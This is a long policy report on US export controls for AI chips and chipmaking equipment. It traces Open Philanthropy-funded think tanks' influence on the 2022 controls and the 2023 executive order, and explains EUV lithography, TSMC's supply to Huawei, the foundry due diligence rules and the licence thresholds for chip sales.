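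RAND and the Horizon Institute for Public Service are two other recipients that matter for chip policy. RAND is a large research organisation that advises the US government, and Matheny became its head after leaving the White House in 2022. Horizon places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays many of their salaries. Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

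| Recipient | Grants from Open Philanthropy | Use |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million (January 2019), $8 million (January 2021), $38.9 million (August 2021) | Launch and general support |
| RAND | $5.5 million and $10.5 million (2023), then $6 million, $5 million and $2.5 million | At Matheny's discretion |
| Horizon | About $2.9 million (2022) | First group of fellows |

The CSET grants add up to $101.9 million. Press reports often give $97 million, which seems to combine the first grant with a 2021 grant reported as $42 million and leave out the $8 million. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny put the first RAND gift into a training programme for technology policy and a research fund, and part of the second went to a new centre for China studies. Money given to reduce the risks of AI therefore also paid for expertise on China.

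### What CSET advised

CSET's researchers turned to chips within a year. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies* (2019), Saif Khan identified lithography machines as the main chokepoint in China's supply chain. He estimated that if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all withheld advanced chipmaking equipment, Chinese factories would eventually be unable to make chips finer than 90 nanometres, while leading AI chips needed 16 nanometres or less. An endnote linked this to Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence, published that summer. Khan also listed the drawbacks: lost sales, manufacturers moving to countries without controls, and Chinese retaliation.

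His colleague Carrick Flynn compared the possible targets in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020). He argued that controls on general-purpose software would fail because companies publish it freely, whereas the machines that make chips are rare, enormous and easy to track. He advised against broad controls on chips until equipment controls were in place, since a country that can't buy chips will learn to make them. He gave the example of China's TaihuLight supercomputer, which ranked as the world's fastest for two years. When US rules stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used its own designs instead, so Intel lost income while Chinese chip designers gained money and experience.

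Khan and Flynn (2020) completed the strategy in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, which proposed denying China chipmaking equipment while still selling it chips for peaceful commercial purposes. They estimated that losing the equipment would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3% to 0.2%. China would then have to import its best chips, and the democracies could withhold them from its army and surveillance agencies. Khan (2021) took the same approach in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, recommending that the allies "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses".

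The papers contain some of the language of AI safety. CSET's *AI Chips* promised recommendations on using the allies' advantage to ensure "beneficial development and adoption of AI technologies", and Khan wrote in 2021 that control over chips would help democracies make sure technologies were developed safely and ethically. But the dangers they describe come mostly from the Chinese state: new weapons, mass surveillance and the start of an arms race. The 2019 and 2020 papers do not discuss the possibility that an American laboratory might lose control of its own system, although the risk of accidents had been one of Open Philanthropy's main reasons for founding CSET.

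### How officials made the October 2022 controls

The fullest account of what happened next is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), for which reporters interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. It begins in 2019, before CSET had any influence, when the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that cannot receive American technology without a licence. This had little effect, because suppliers could say that goods made abroad were not US exports. In 2020 officials used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American technology, to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. They also pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China.

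Outside government, CSET and the NSCAI were working on the same idea. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China that he and his colleagues had noticed the chokepoint in chipmaking, and that the Trump administration had shown that the legal tools to use it already existed. The commission recommended export controls on China in its 2021 final report.

That year McGuire, Matheny and Khan joined the Biden administration, along with two other CSET scholars, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra. They took posts on the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and in the White House science office. Their superiors had already told them during the presidential transition to begin work on controls for chipmaking equipment. They turned their ideas into a plan with the support of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser.

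The plan soon went beyond the published advice by covering AI chips as well as equipment and by using the foreign direct product rule to bind companies in other countries. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explained at the time that a narrower ban would be weak because China deliberately mixes civilian and military technology, so a seller can't reliably supply one side and refuse the other.

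Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. He brought together the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, whose cooperation the NSC needed. The group worked within existing law, and a former Commerce official said they "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". President Biden asked for the controls to be "surgical", though four people familiar with his instructions recalled him saying "Go for the jugular" about economic and technological competition with China in general. He approved the plan by early 2022.

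The Commerce Department had to carry out the policy through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences. Alan Estevez, a longtime defence official, headed BIS, according to The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (2026). The United States had spent months asking the Netherlands and Japan to join, without success. Estevez said the government was willing to go first, as a "down payment" to show its allies that it would bear some of the cost.

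Two events sped up the rule. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Then, in August 2022, China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan with missile tests and large military exercises. A former official said the controls were not a response to the exercises, though the exercises made the need for speed clearer. That month officials told Nvidia it would need licences for its two best AI chips. On 7 October BIS published the full rule, which restricted chips and equipment under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse applications for China unless there was a strong reason to grant them. Matheny had left the White House in June, after Biden approved the controls.

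### The reasons they gave

Sullivan explained the new policy in Washington on 16 September 2022. He said the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as semiconductors, but that this was no longer enough: "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Open Philanthropy had founded CSET three years earlier, partly because it feared that officials thought too much about staying ahead.

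The rule's official aims also concerned China. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* summarises them as keeping China from obtaining high-end chips with potential military uses, building supercomputers and making advanced chips itself. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, described the aims more broadly to Palmer (2023) in *'An Act of War'*, saying that there were "key tech areas that China should not advance in" and that they happened to be the ones that would power future economic growth.

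A person who mainly fears accidents might still want a large lead, since a developer with no close rival has more time to be careful. Many effective altruists also point to China's military ambitions for AI and its lack of research guardrails, according to Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. But Sullivan did not make this case in public. Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, gave reasons similar to Sullivan's in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said that hardware would be America's advantage for several years, and that American chips should not help Chinese data centres reach the frontier or compete with US companies.

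### RAND and the executive order of 2023

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 directed a federal agency to write safety standards and required developers of the most powerful models to report on their work, including safety test results, to the government. The order applied to American companies, which the chip controls had regulated only as exporters.

RAND contributed to the order, though people disagree about how much. Shortly before the signing, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner. In December, Politico reported that a senior RAND scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the order's fourth section. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), repeated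 this in a letter to Matheny and demanded an explanation.

Cruz pointed out that the order also contained all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to Congress that September. This is weaker evidence than the drafts because Alstott testified only weeks before the signing, when much of the text probably existed already. His testimony may have reflected the order as much as shaped it. Cruz also described the order as a plan to control speech, but the drafting history does not establish that much larger charge.

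RAND's spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions of Biden's executive order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes him explaining that RAND researches important subjects and then shares its research. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements can be true if Matheny's staff supplied text and he did not.

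In April 2023 Alstott sent several people a proposal for the government to license the development of advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said the proposal was not yet final. The order that Biden later signed included reporting duties but not the licensing Alstott had proposed.

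### What the critics claim, and how those they named reply

Most critics cite the same documented grants and jobs but draw different conclusions from them. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, a left-wing account, claims that the October 2022 controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. Its evidence is that CSET's members and alumni had written about such controls and then held White House jobs in which they could shape them. This shows that they had the ideas and the opportunity, but not that CSET kept directing them after they left. CSET says it keeps "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, whoever funds them.

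Critics on the right suspect commercial motives. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant for the foundation, later sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny joined the trust that oversees the company in 2023. Cruz concluded that large AI companies were steering policy from inside the administration to hold back competitors.

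The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces Buchanan's White House appointment through government records. Matheny brought him in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it each month, so taxpayers paid for his government work. The newspaper cautions that ties to a donor do not prove that the donor dictated anyone's views, because donors often choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

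The Horizon fellowships are more open to question because the nonprofit can pay the salary of someone working for a senator. In 2023 Politico found Horizon fellows in the offices of four senators active on AI, including the three main allies of then Majority Leader Chuck Schumer in writing AI legislation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because fellows might draft laws on matters in which their funders had a stake.

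Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director and a former CSET researcher, answered that the programme pursues no particular policy, does not choose which office a fellow joins and does not select fellows for belief in long-term AI risk. The evidence on selection is mixed. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Some fellows have since published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

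Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected instead that attention to extinction would distract Congress from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy, and that licences would entrench the leading companies. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the largest companies and spare the smaller ones. He called it "misguided" to think the foundation or its grantees acted for financial gain. Moskovitz promised to give away any return on his Anthropic shares. In 2025 he moved the shares, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

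The commercial theory fits the licensing proposals better than the chip controls. Anthropic was a young company when Biden approved those controls, and the first Trump administration had begun to restrict Chinese chipmaking before Anthropic existed. Anthropic now strongly supports export controls, but its support came too late to explain how they began.

### Who enlisted whom

Safety advocates may have enlisted the state to pursue their goals. Open Philanthropy paid for a think tank that produced a plan and trained people for government, and within about two years those people were writing policy in the White House. Alternatively, officials who already wanted to hold China back may have used expertise that safety funders had paid for.

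The October 2022 controls fit the second account better. The Trump administration had already used the legal tools, and a commission created by Congress had also recommended export controls. The CSET alumni were assigned the work by their superiors and needed four departments to agree. The resulting controls were broader than CSET had proposed and did nothing to slow a dangerous project in the United States. Some kind of chip controls would probably have come without Open Philanthropy, but they might have come later and been designed with a poorer understanding of which machines mattered. Allen considers CSET and the NSCAI the two most influential outside institutions in shaping the policy.

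The 2023 order fits the first account better. It imposed duties on American developers and addressed dangers from the models themselves, and people at RAND who feared catastrophe supplied some of its text. Even then, the government adopted only the mildest part of what Alstott had proposed.

The motives behind chip controls are hard to separate. Open Philanthropy chose Matheny because he was both an intelligence official and worried about technological risk, and someone with that background could favour the controls for either reason or both. Callon's study suggests looking at the terms on which each party joined. The safety advocates helped persuade officials that controlling chips gives influence over AI, but the officials decided the purpose of withholding them, which in 2022 was to secure a lead over China.

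### Access after January 2025

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Over the following months, his administration dismantled much of the bureaucracy that had produced the chip controls. In April he dismissed David Feith, whom he had appointed to run technology policy at the NSC, and the administration later closed Feith's directorate. The State Department closed its office for critical technologies in July. BIS lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licences. One former official told The Wire China, "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists." The State Department responded that the reorganisation had sped up decisions without harming its core work.

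Decisions moved to a few people, chiefly Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, could appeal to Trump directly. In August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump approved licences for certain advanced chips. Khan had suggested in 2021 that the allies might offer looser controls in exchange for lower Chinese subsidies, but he objected to selling a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip, the B300. He said Chinese companies could buy enough of them to make up for the lower performance, and that unlimited sales would amount to cancelling the policy.

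Other former Biden officials protested against the December decision. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) replied that their fears made sense only if superintelligence was near, and that AI progress had reached a plateau. The advances of 2026 have disproved the plateau claim. But the assumption that superintelligence is near does matter to many safety advocates who support the controls, though it matters less to someone who simply wants to weaken the Chinese army.

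Safety advocates had little more success with rules for American AI labs. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, says Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly persuaded Trump in May 2026 to drop an executive order that would have regulated the most advanced models. Trump later issued a weaker order.

Their remaining access is mostly through Congress and the think tanks, where they have common ground with politicians who are hawkish on China. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One fellow worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another went to BIS and studied whether export controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology, which is a safety question. Both received offers to stay in government.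 The Center for a New American Security, which has received several Open Philanthropy grants, has also argued against selling AI chips to China, though CNAS (2025) conceded "some merit" in the argument that sales keep Chinese engineers tied to Nvidia's software.

Conservatives have reached similar positions for their own reasons. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and presents the ban as an "America First" policy. In March 2025, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published a report on chip smuggling, and within an hour Nvidia had asked him for a meeting.

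The closest documented link between a safety-funded group and a China hawk in Congress is a Horizon fellowship in the office of Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. During the fellowship, his office and that of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote joint letters about Nvidia's dealings with China and its alleged use of gaps in the export rules. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which senators then added to their version of the annual defence bill. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write the act, and Horizon says that host offices alone decide what fellows do. The act would give American customers priority over foreign customers in buying the best chips. That would leave fewer chips for China and more for American laboratories, regardless of what those laboratories were building.

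## Lithography machines and chip factories

A government that wants to keep AI chips from a rival has to stop the rival from making them as well as buying them, so the October 2022 controls also covered chipmaking equipment. The two most important companies here are ASML, which makes EUV machines, and TSMC, which runs chip factories.

### Why leading chips need EUV light

Engineers measure how fine a printed pattern is by its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one printed line to the next. The smallest half-pitch a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

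k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best machines of the older kind use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A film of water under the lens raises their NA to 1.35, which is why the industry calls them immersion machines. Their limit is about 36 nanometres. ASML's standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, for a limit of about 10. (Names such as "7-nanometre" refer to generations of manufacturing and don't measure any actual feature.)

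EUV light is very hard to produce and steer. Inside the machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine has to direct the light through a vacuum with mirrors. ASML spent about two decades making this work. The company relies on specialised suppliers such as Zeiss, the German company that polishes the mirrors. The light source comes from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, and this American link matters for the legal claims described below.

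A chipmaker without EUV can split one fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another, a technique called multi-patterning. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* compares it to overlaying several less detailed stencils. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way. But each extra exposure takes machine time and must line up with the others to within a few nanometres, so costs rise and more chips fail.

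### From wafers to AI chips

TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 on wafers 300 millimetres across. The bare chip, or die, covers 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The wafer has about 87 times the area of a die, but some of that area is lost because rectangular dies don't fit neatly along its round edge. A common estimate of the number of dies lost is πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a die. This gives a loss of about 23 dies, leaving roughly 63 whole ones. If 70% of them work (an assumption, since neither company publishes the figure), a wafer yields about 44 usable chips.

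Epoch AI counted 15 million H100-equivalents of AI compute worldwide in January 2026. At 44 chips per wafer, making that many H100s would take about 340,000 wafers, or about 2% of the more than 16 million wafers that TSMC's factories can process in a year. TSMC's largest sites each handle more than 100,000 wafers a month, so one of them could process all 340,000 in under four months.

The number of lithography machines needed is just as small. Suppose each wafer needs 14 EUV exposures, and a machine exposes 160 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time. The job would take about 4.8 million exposures, and one machine can do about 980,000 a year. Five machines could finish in a year, and ASML sells 40 to 50 a year. These figures are rough. Newer chips such as Nvidia's B200 join two large dies, and memory and packaging often limit output before lithography does.

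A government that controls a handful of factories can therefore limit the supply of AI chips to the whole world. Small leaks are also serious, because a few EUV machines in the wrong country could in principle print millions of AI chips. However, the machines would be useless without hundreds of other tools, a steady flow of spare parts and engineers who know how to run them.

### Dutch licences and American claims

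ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export its advanced machines. In 2019, under pressure from the first Trump administration, the Dutch government let a licence lapse that would have allowed ASML to ship its first EUV machine to China. ASML has never delivered one there.

The Netherlands next agreed, in March 2023, to restrict the most advanced DUV machines, starting with the NXT:2000i, which can print chips at 14 nanometres and finer. In September 2024 it extended its licensing to two slightly older models that the United States was already trying to control.

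One of the two ways the United States can claim authority over a machine built in the Netherlands is through the machine's American parts. Normally a foreign product falls under US export rules only if American parts exceed a set share of its value. According to CSIS, officials cut that share to zero for advanced lithography in October 2023, so any American part was enough.

The US foreign direct product rule can reach goods with no American parts in them. It applies to an item made abroad if the item, or the major equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of specified US technology or software. Nearly every advanced fab uses American tools from companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can need a US licence. TSMC has strong reasons to comply, because it would struggle to keep its factories running without American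 equipment and service.

In December 2024, US officials extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, having used it against Huawei in 2020 and for advanced chips in 2022. Until then, a company could build a tool in an overseas factory and sell it to an advanced Chinese fab as long as no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. After the change, a foreign-made tool could fall under US export controls if it contained a single US chip. The new rule also added controls on tools useful for multi-patterning. But it exempted countries with similar controls of their own, including the Netherlands and Japan, so the Dutch government still had the main control over ASML's exports.

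Taiwan also has its own export licences. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to a list of organisations that Taiwanese companies may supply only with a permit. Taiwanese officials also require TSMC to keep its newest manufacturing processes in Taiwan for a time before using them in plants abroad. This protects Taiwan's importance to its allies and would apply even if China were no threat to anyone else.

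### What China can still buy, and the bill to stop it

Under these restrictions, ASML can still sell older DUV machines to China, which accounted for 33% of the company's revenue in 2025, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*. Non-American engineers can also maintain many of the machines Chinese fabs already own.

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Its sponsors want to ban sales of DUV immersion machines and certain etching tools to anyone in China, including fabs that make only older kinds of chip, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. The bill as introduced would also write restrictions on five Chinese chip companies into law. It would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, after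 which the United States would widen the foreign direct product rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the act's servicing clause critical. A ban on new sales lets a fab keep using the machines it has, but lithography machines need constant adjustment and spare parts, so a ban on servicing would gradually reduce what the fab can make. ChinaTalk also notes that once the controls were law, no later president could undo them alone.

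The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). By then its supporters had softened it, though TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026) reported that the nationwide limit on ASML's immersion machines had survived. Neither chamber had held a floor vote when TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* later described the bill. The sponsors give two reasons for the bill, neither of which concerns accidents at an American laboratory. They say they want to keep the American lead over China in AI, and to end a disadvantage for American toolmakers, whose foreign competitors can make sales that they can't.

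### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

Export law has barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. In 2024, a die that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, was found to match one inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. Lennart Heim, then at RAND and a lead author on the 2024 case for governing compute, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design and that Huawei most likely received them. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reported his estimate and said the Commerce Department was investigating.

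A supplier might not notice three million dies. Even if each had been as large as an H100, they would have filled fewer than 50,000 wafers, little more than a day's production for all of TSMC's factories.

TSMC stopped deliveries to Sophgo and denied supplying Huawei after September 2020. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. Fines in such cases can reach twice the value of the sales, which is the basis for the possible billion-dollar penalty. Officials had taken no formal action against TSMC when Tom's Hardware published *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*.

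Huawei's processors still contained dies made by TSMC after the ban. In October 2025, TechInsights took apart several samples of Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, and again found TSMC dies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TechInsights also found components from Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older type of high-bandwidth memory.

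### The foundry due diligence rule

A foundry often can't tell what it is making. The customer sends a design file, which the contract may forbid the foundry to analyse, and the chip's performance may be hard to work out from the file anyway. Another company may then package the finished die, which can become part of a more powerful product. Before 2025, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it later concluded that chips below that count could also exceed the legal performance limit.

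In January 2025 BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) bases the test on two facts that are easier to check than performance: the manufacturing process, which the foundry always knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, gives the thresholds. A foundry works through the rule as follows:

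1. It checks the manufacturing process. BIS presumes that any logic chip (a processor, as opposed to memory) made at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer is a controlled AI chip for data centres.
2. It checks who designed the chip. The presumption falls away if the designer is "approved" or "authorized".
3. If the designer is neither, the foundry can package the chip itself and confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the basic limit. An H100 has 80 billion.
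4. If another company does the packaging, that company can confirm the count, provided BIS has approved it. The first list had 24 such companies.
5. If all of these fail, the foundry must treat the chip as a controlled AI chip and obtain a licence wherever the export rules require one.

Approved designers are companies that US officials have vetted. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. Authorized designers have a temporary status for companies that have no Chinese parent and are based in Taiwan or in certain countries friendly to the United States. At first they only had to agree to give the foundry information about themselves. After a cut-off date they must also have applied for approval, and the status expires 180 days after they apply. In April 2026 BIS moved the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December, partly because it needed more time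 to process applications (BIS, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026).

The rule also requires foundries to send BIS, every quarter, the name and address of each authorized designer, the products and quantities sold, and a completed vetting form. The form covers warning signs such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying. BIS put this duty on foundries because few of them can make advanced chips, while there are many designers and packagers.

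Its weakness was in the third and fourth steps. According to 이, the concern was that Chinese investors could set up a company in South-East Asia, divide an AI chip into parts that each stayed under the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. For example, a design with 80 billion transistors could be split into three chips of about 27 billion each, all of which would pass.

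BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, closed those two steps to designers located in, or with an ultimate parent based in, certain countries. These are the countries on the US lists of concern, such as China and Russia, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers can use only the second step. A company with a Chinese parent can't use that step either, because BIS doesn't accept such companies as approved or authorized designers, so the foundry would need a licence.

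In the Huawei case, the rule of January 2025 could still have let TSMC supply a Chinese designer like Sophgo without a licence if TSMC or an approved packager had confirmed a low enough transistor count. Since November 2026, a low count no longer exempts such a sale. The change also burdens honest firms. Small designers in Singapore or Malaysia that relied on the transistor test must now seek approval, and Samsung and five other Korean companies on the list of packagers may lose business. The new rule also does not stop a designer that hides its real owner well enough.

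### China's own chips

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made on DUV machines by multi-patterning. Khan had forecast a 90-nanometre limit on the assumption that the allies would withhold advanced equipment. They withheld only part of it, and late enough for Chinese companies to stockpile. The rules also restricted advanced fabs but let older ones keep buying. CSIS describes an overhead track that carried wafers between an advanced SMIC fab and an older one, so that the two worked as a single factory. In December 2024 BIS told exporters to treat such a connection as a warning sign.

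Making one good phone processor is easier than making millions of large AI chips. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, they would have added little more than 1% to the world's stock. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Some of Huawei's earlier chips used dies made by TSMC, so its sales overstate how many chips Chinese fabs can make by themselves.

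A Chinese fab that solved its lithography problems would still need high-bandwidth memory to go with its processors. The United States banned sales of most such memory to China in December 2024. At the time, according to CSIS, Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered even the generation that Huawei was buying from Samsung.

China is also trying to build EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took many years to get from its first prototypes to machines reliable enough for a factory, which is a reason to expect delay. But the Shenzhen team knows the approach works and has experienced engineers to help copy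 it.

### Rare earths and the affiliates rule

China also controls a chokepoint, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many other things. In autumn 2025, it used that position against American export controls.

On 30 September 2025 BIS published the affiliates rule. Until then, a company on the Entity List, the US blacklist, could keep buying through subsidiaries that officials had not yet found and listed. CSIS names several chip companies linked to Huawei that did this. The new rule would automatically extend the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. On 9 October China announced broad restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets.

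President Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in South Korea. China suspended its October restrictions, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025). According to the Federal Register (2025), the US suspension ran until 9 November 2026, and the rule was to return the next day unless BIS extended the suspension.

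Farrell and Newman had argued that lopsided networks let powerful states coerce others without much fear of retaliation. In this case retaliation came within ten days, and the United States suspended a control for a year. The trade is worrying for anyone who hopes to use chipmaking to contain dangerous AI. A government can give up an export rule in exchange for magnets if the rule's purpose is advantage over a rival, but an arrangement meant to prevent a catastrophe would have to survive such bargaining.

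### Who holds the factories and machines

ASML and TSMC could each turn a customer away, but the important refusals come from governments. The Netherlands can block ASML's exports, Taiwan can block TSMC's, and the United States claims some authority over both. Its claim is stronger over TSMC. With ASML, it has relied more on persuading the Dutch government, and the MATCH Act would partly replace that persuasion with a deadline.

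National-security actors decide what refusing to supply is meant to achieve. According to a press release from BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, which BIS then issued. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout, but only because an executive order made that the government's new term for AI. Its stated concern is that foreign powers could use AI for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. Other controls have economic aims. When the administration set conditions in January 2026 for selling certain AI chips to China, one aim was to protect the foundry capacity available for other advanced chips, according to the Federal Register (2026).

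There is no public record of ASML or TSMC refusing a customer on AI safety grounds. Their known refusals all followed from export law or a suspected breach of it: ASML withheld EUV machines from China, and TSMC withheld chips from Huawei and Sophgo. Neither company would normally know which laboratory will train a model on a given chip, because ASML sells to chipmakers and TSMC mostly makes chips for designers who sell or rent them to someone else.

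ASML knows where it installed its machines, and TSMC knows how many wafers each customer ordered. A treaty body of the kind MIRI proposes would want these production records, but the due diligence rule requires reports to go to BIS, whose task is to look for diversion.

A Chinese company can get around this control point by using older machines, which need more exposures and produce more failed chips. It can also hide behind an intermediary, but it risks being cut off when someone takes the product apart. Building a domestic EUV industry would remove the dependence, but it takes years and a great deal of state money. Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta don't need these workarounds because they are on BIS's list of approved designers, which lets TSMC make their chips without counting transistors.

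## Licences for selling AI chips abroad

Nvidia can sell a finished chip to a buyer in Texas without a licence, but it needs one from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell the same chip to a buyer in Shenzhen. Since January 2026, its chances of getting one have depended first on the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth.

### Working out TPP from a data sheet

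The H200 data sheet from Nvidia (2023) lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with the footnote "With sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut in which a developer sets half of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern. The chip skips the zeros, and the data sheet counts the skipped work as done. The export rules count only dense operations, meaning those done without the shortcut, which halves the figure to 1,979. This gives

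TPP of the H200 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

Anyone who missed the footnote would get about 31,700 and put the chip on the wrong side of the limit. For the B200, a data sheet from Nvidia (2026) gives 36,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second for a server of eight chips, or 4,500 per chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists the same speed, so

TPP of the B200 = 4,500 × 8 = 36,000.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s and is at about three quarters of both limits. The B200 has a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, 23% over the limit, and exceeds the TPP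 limit by 71%.

The rule gives two examples of chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. AMD's published speed for the MI325X works out at a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit of 21,000. Officials therefore seem to have chosen which chips to allow and then set the limit to fit them. The rule does not link the limit to the computing power that a dangerous model would need.

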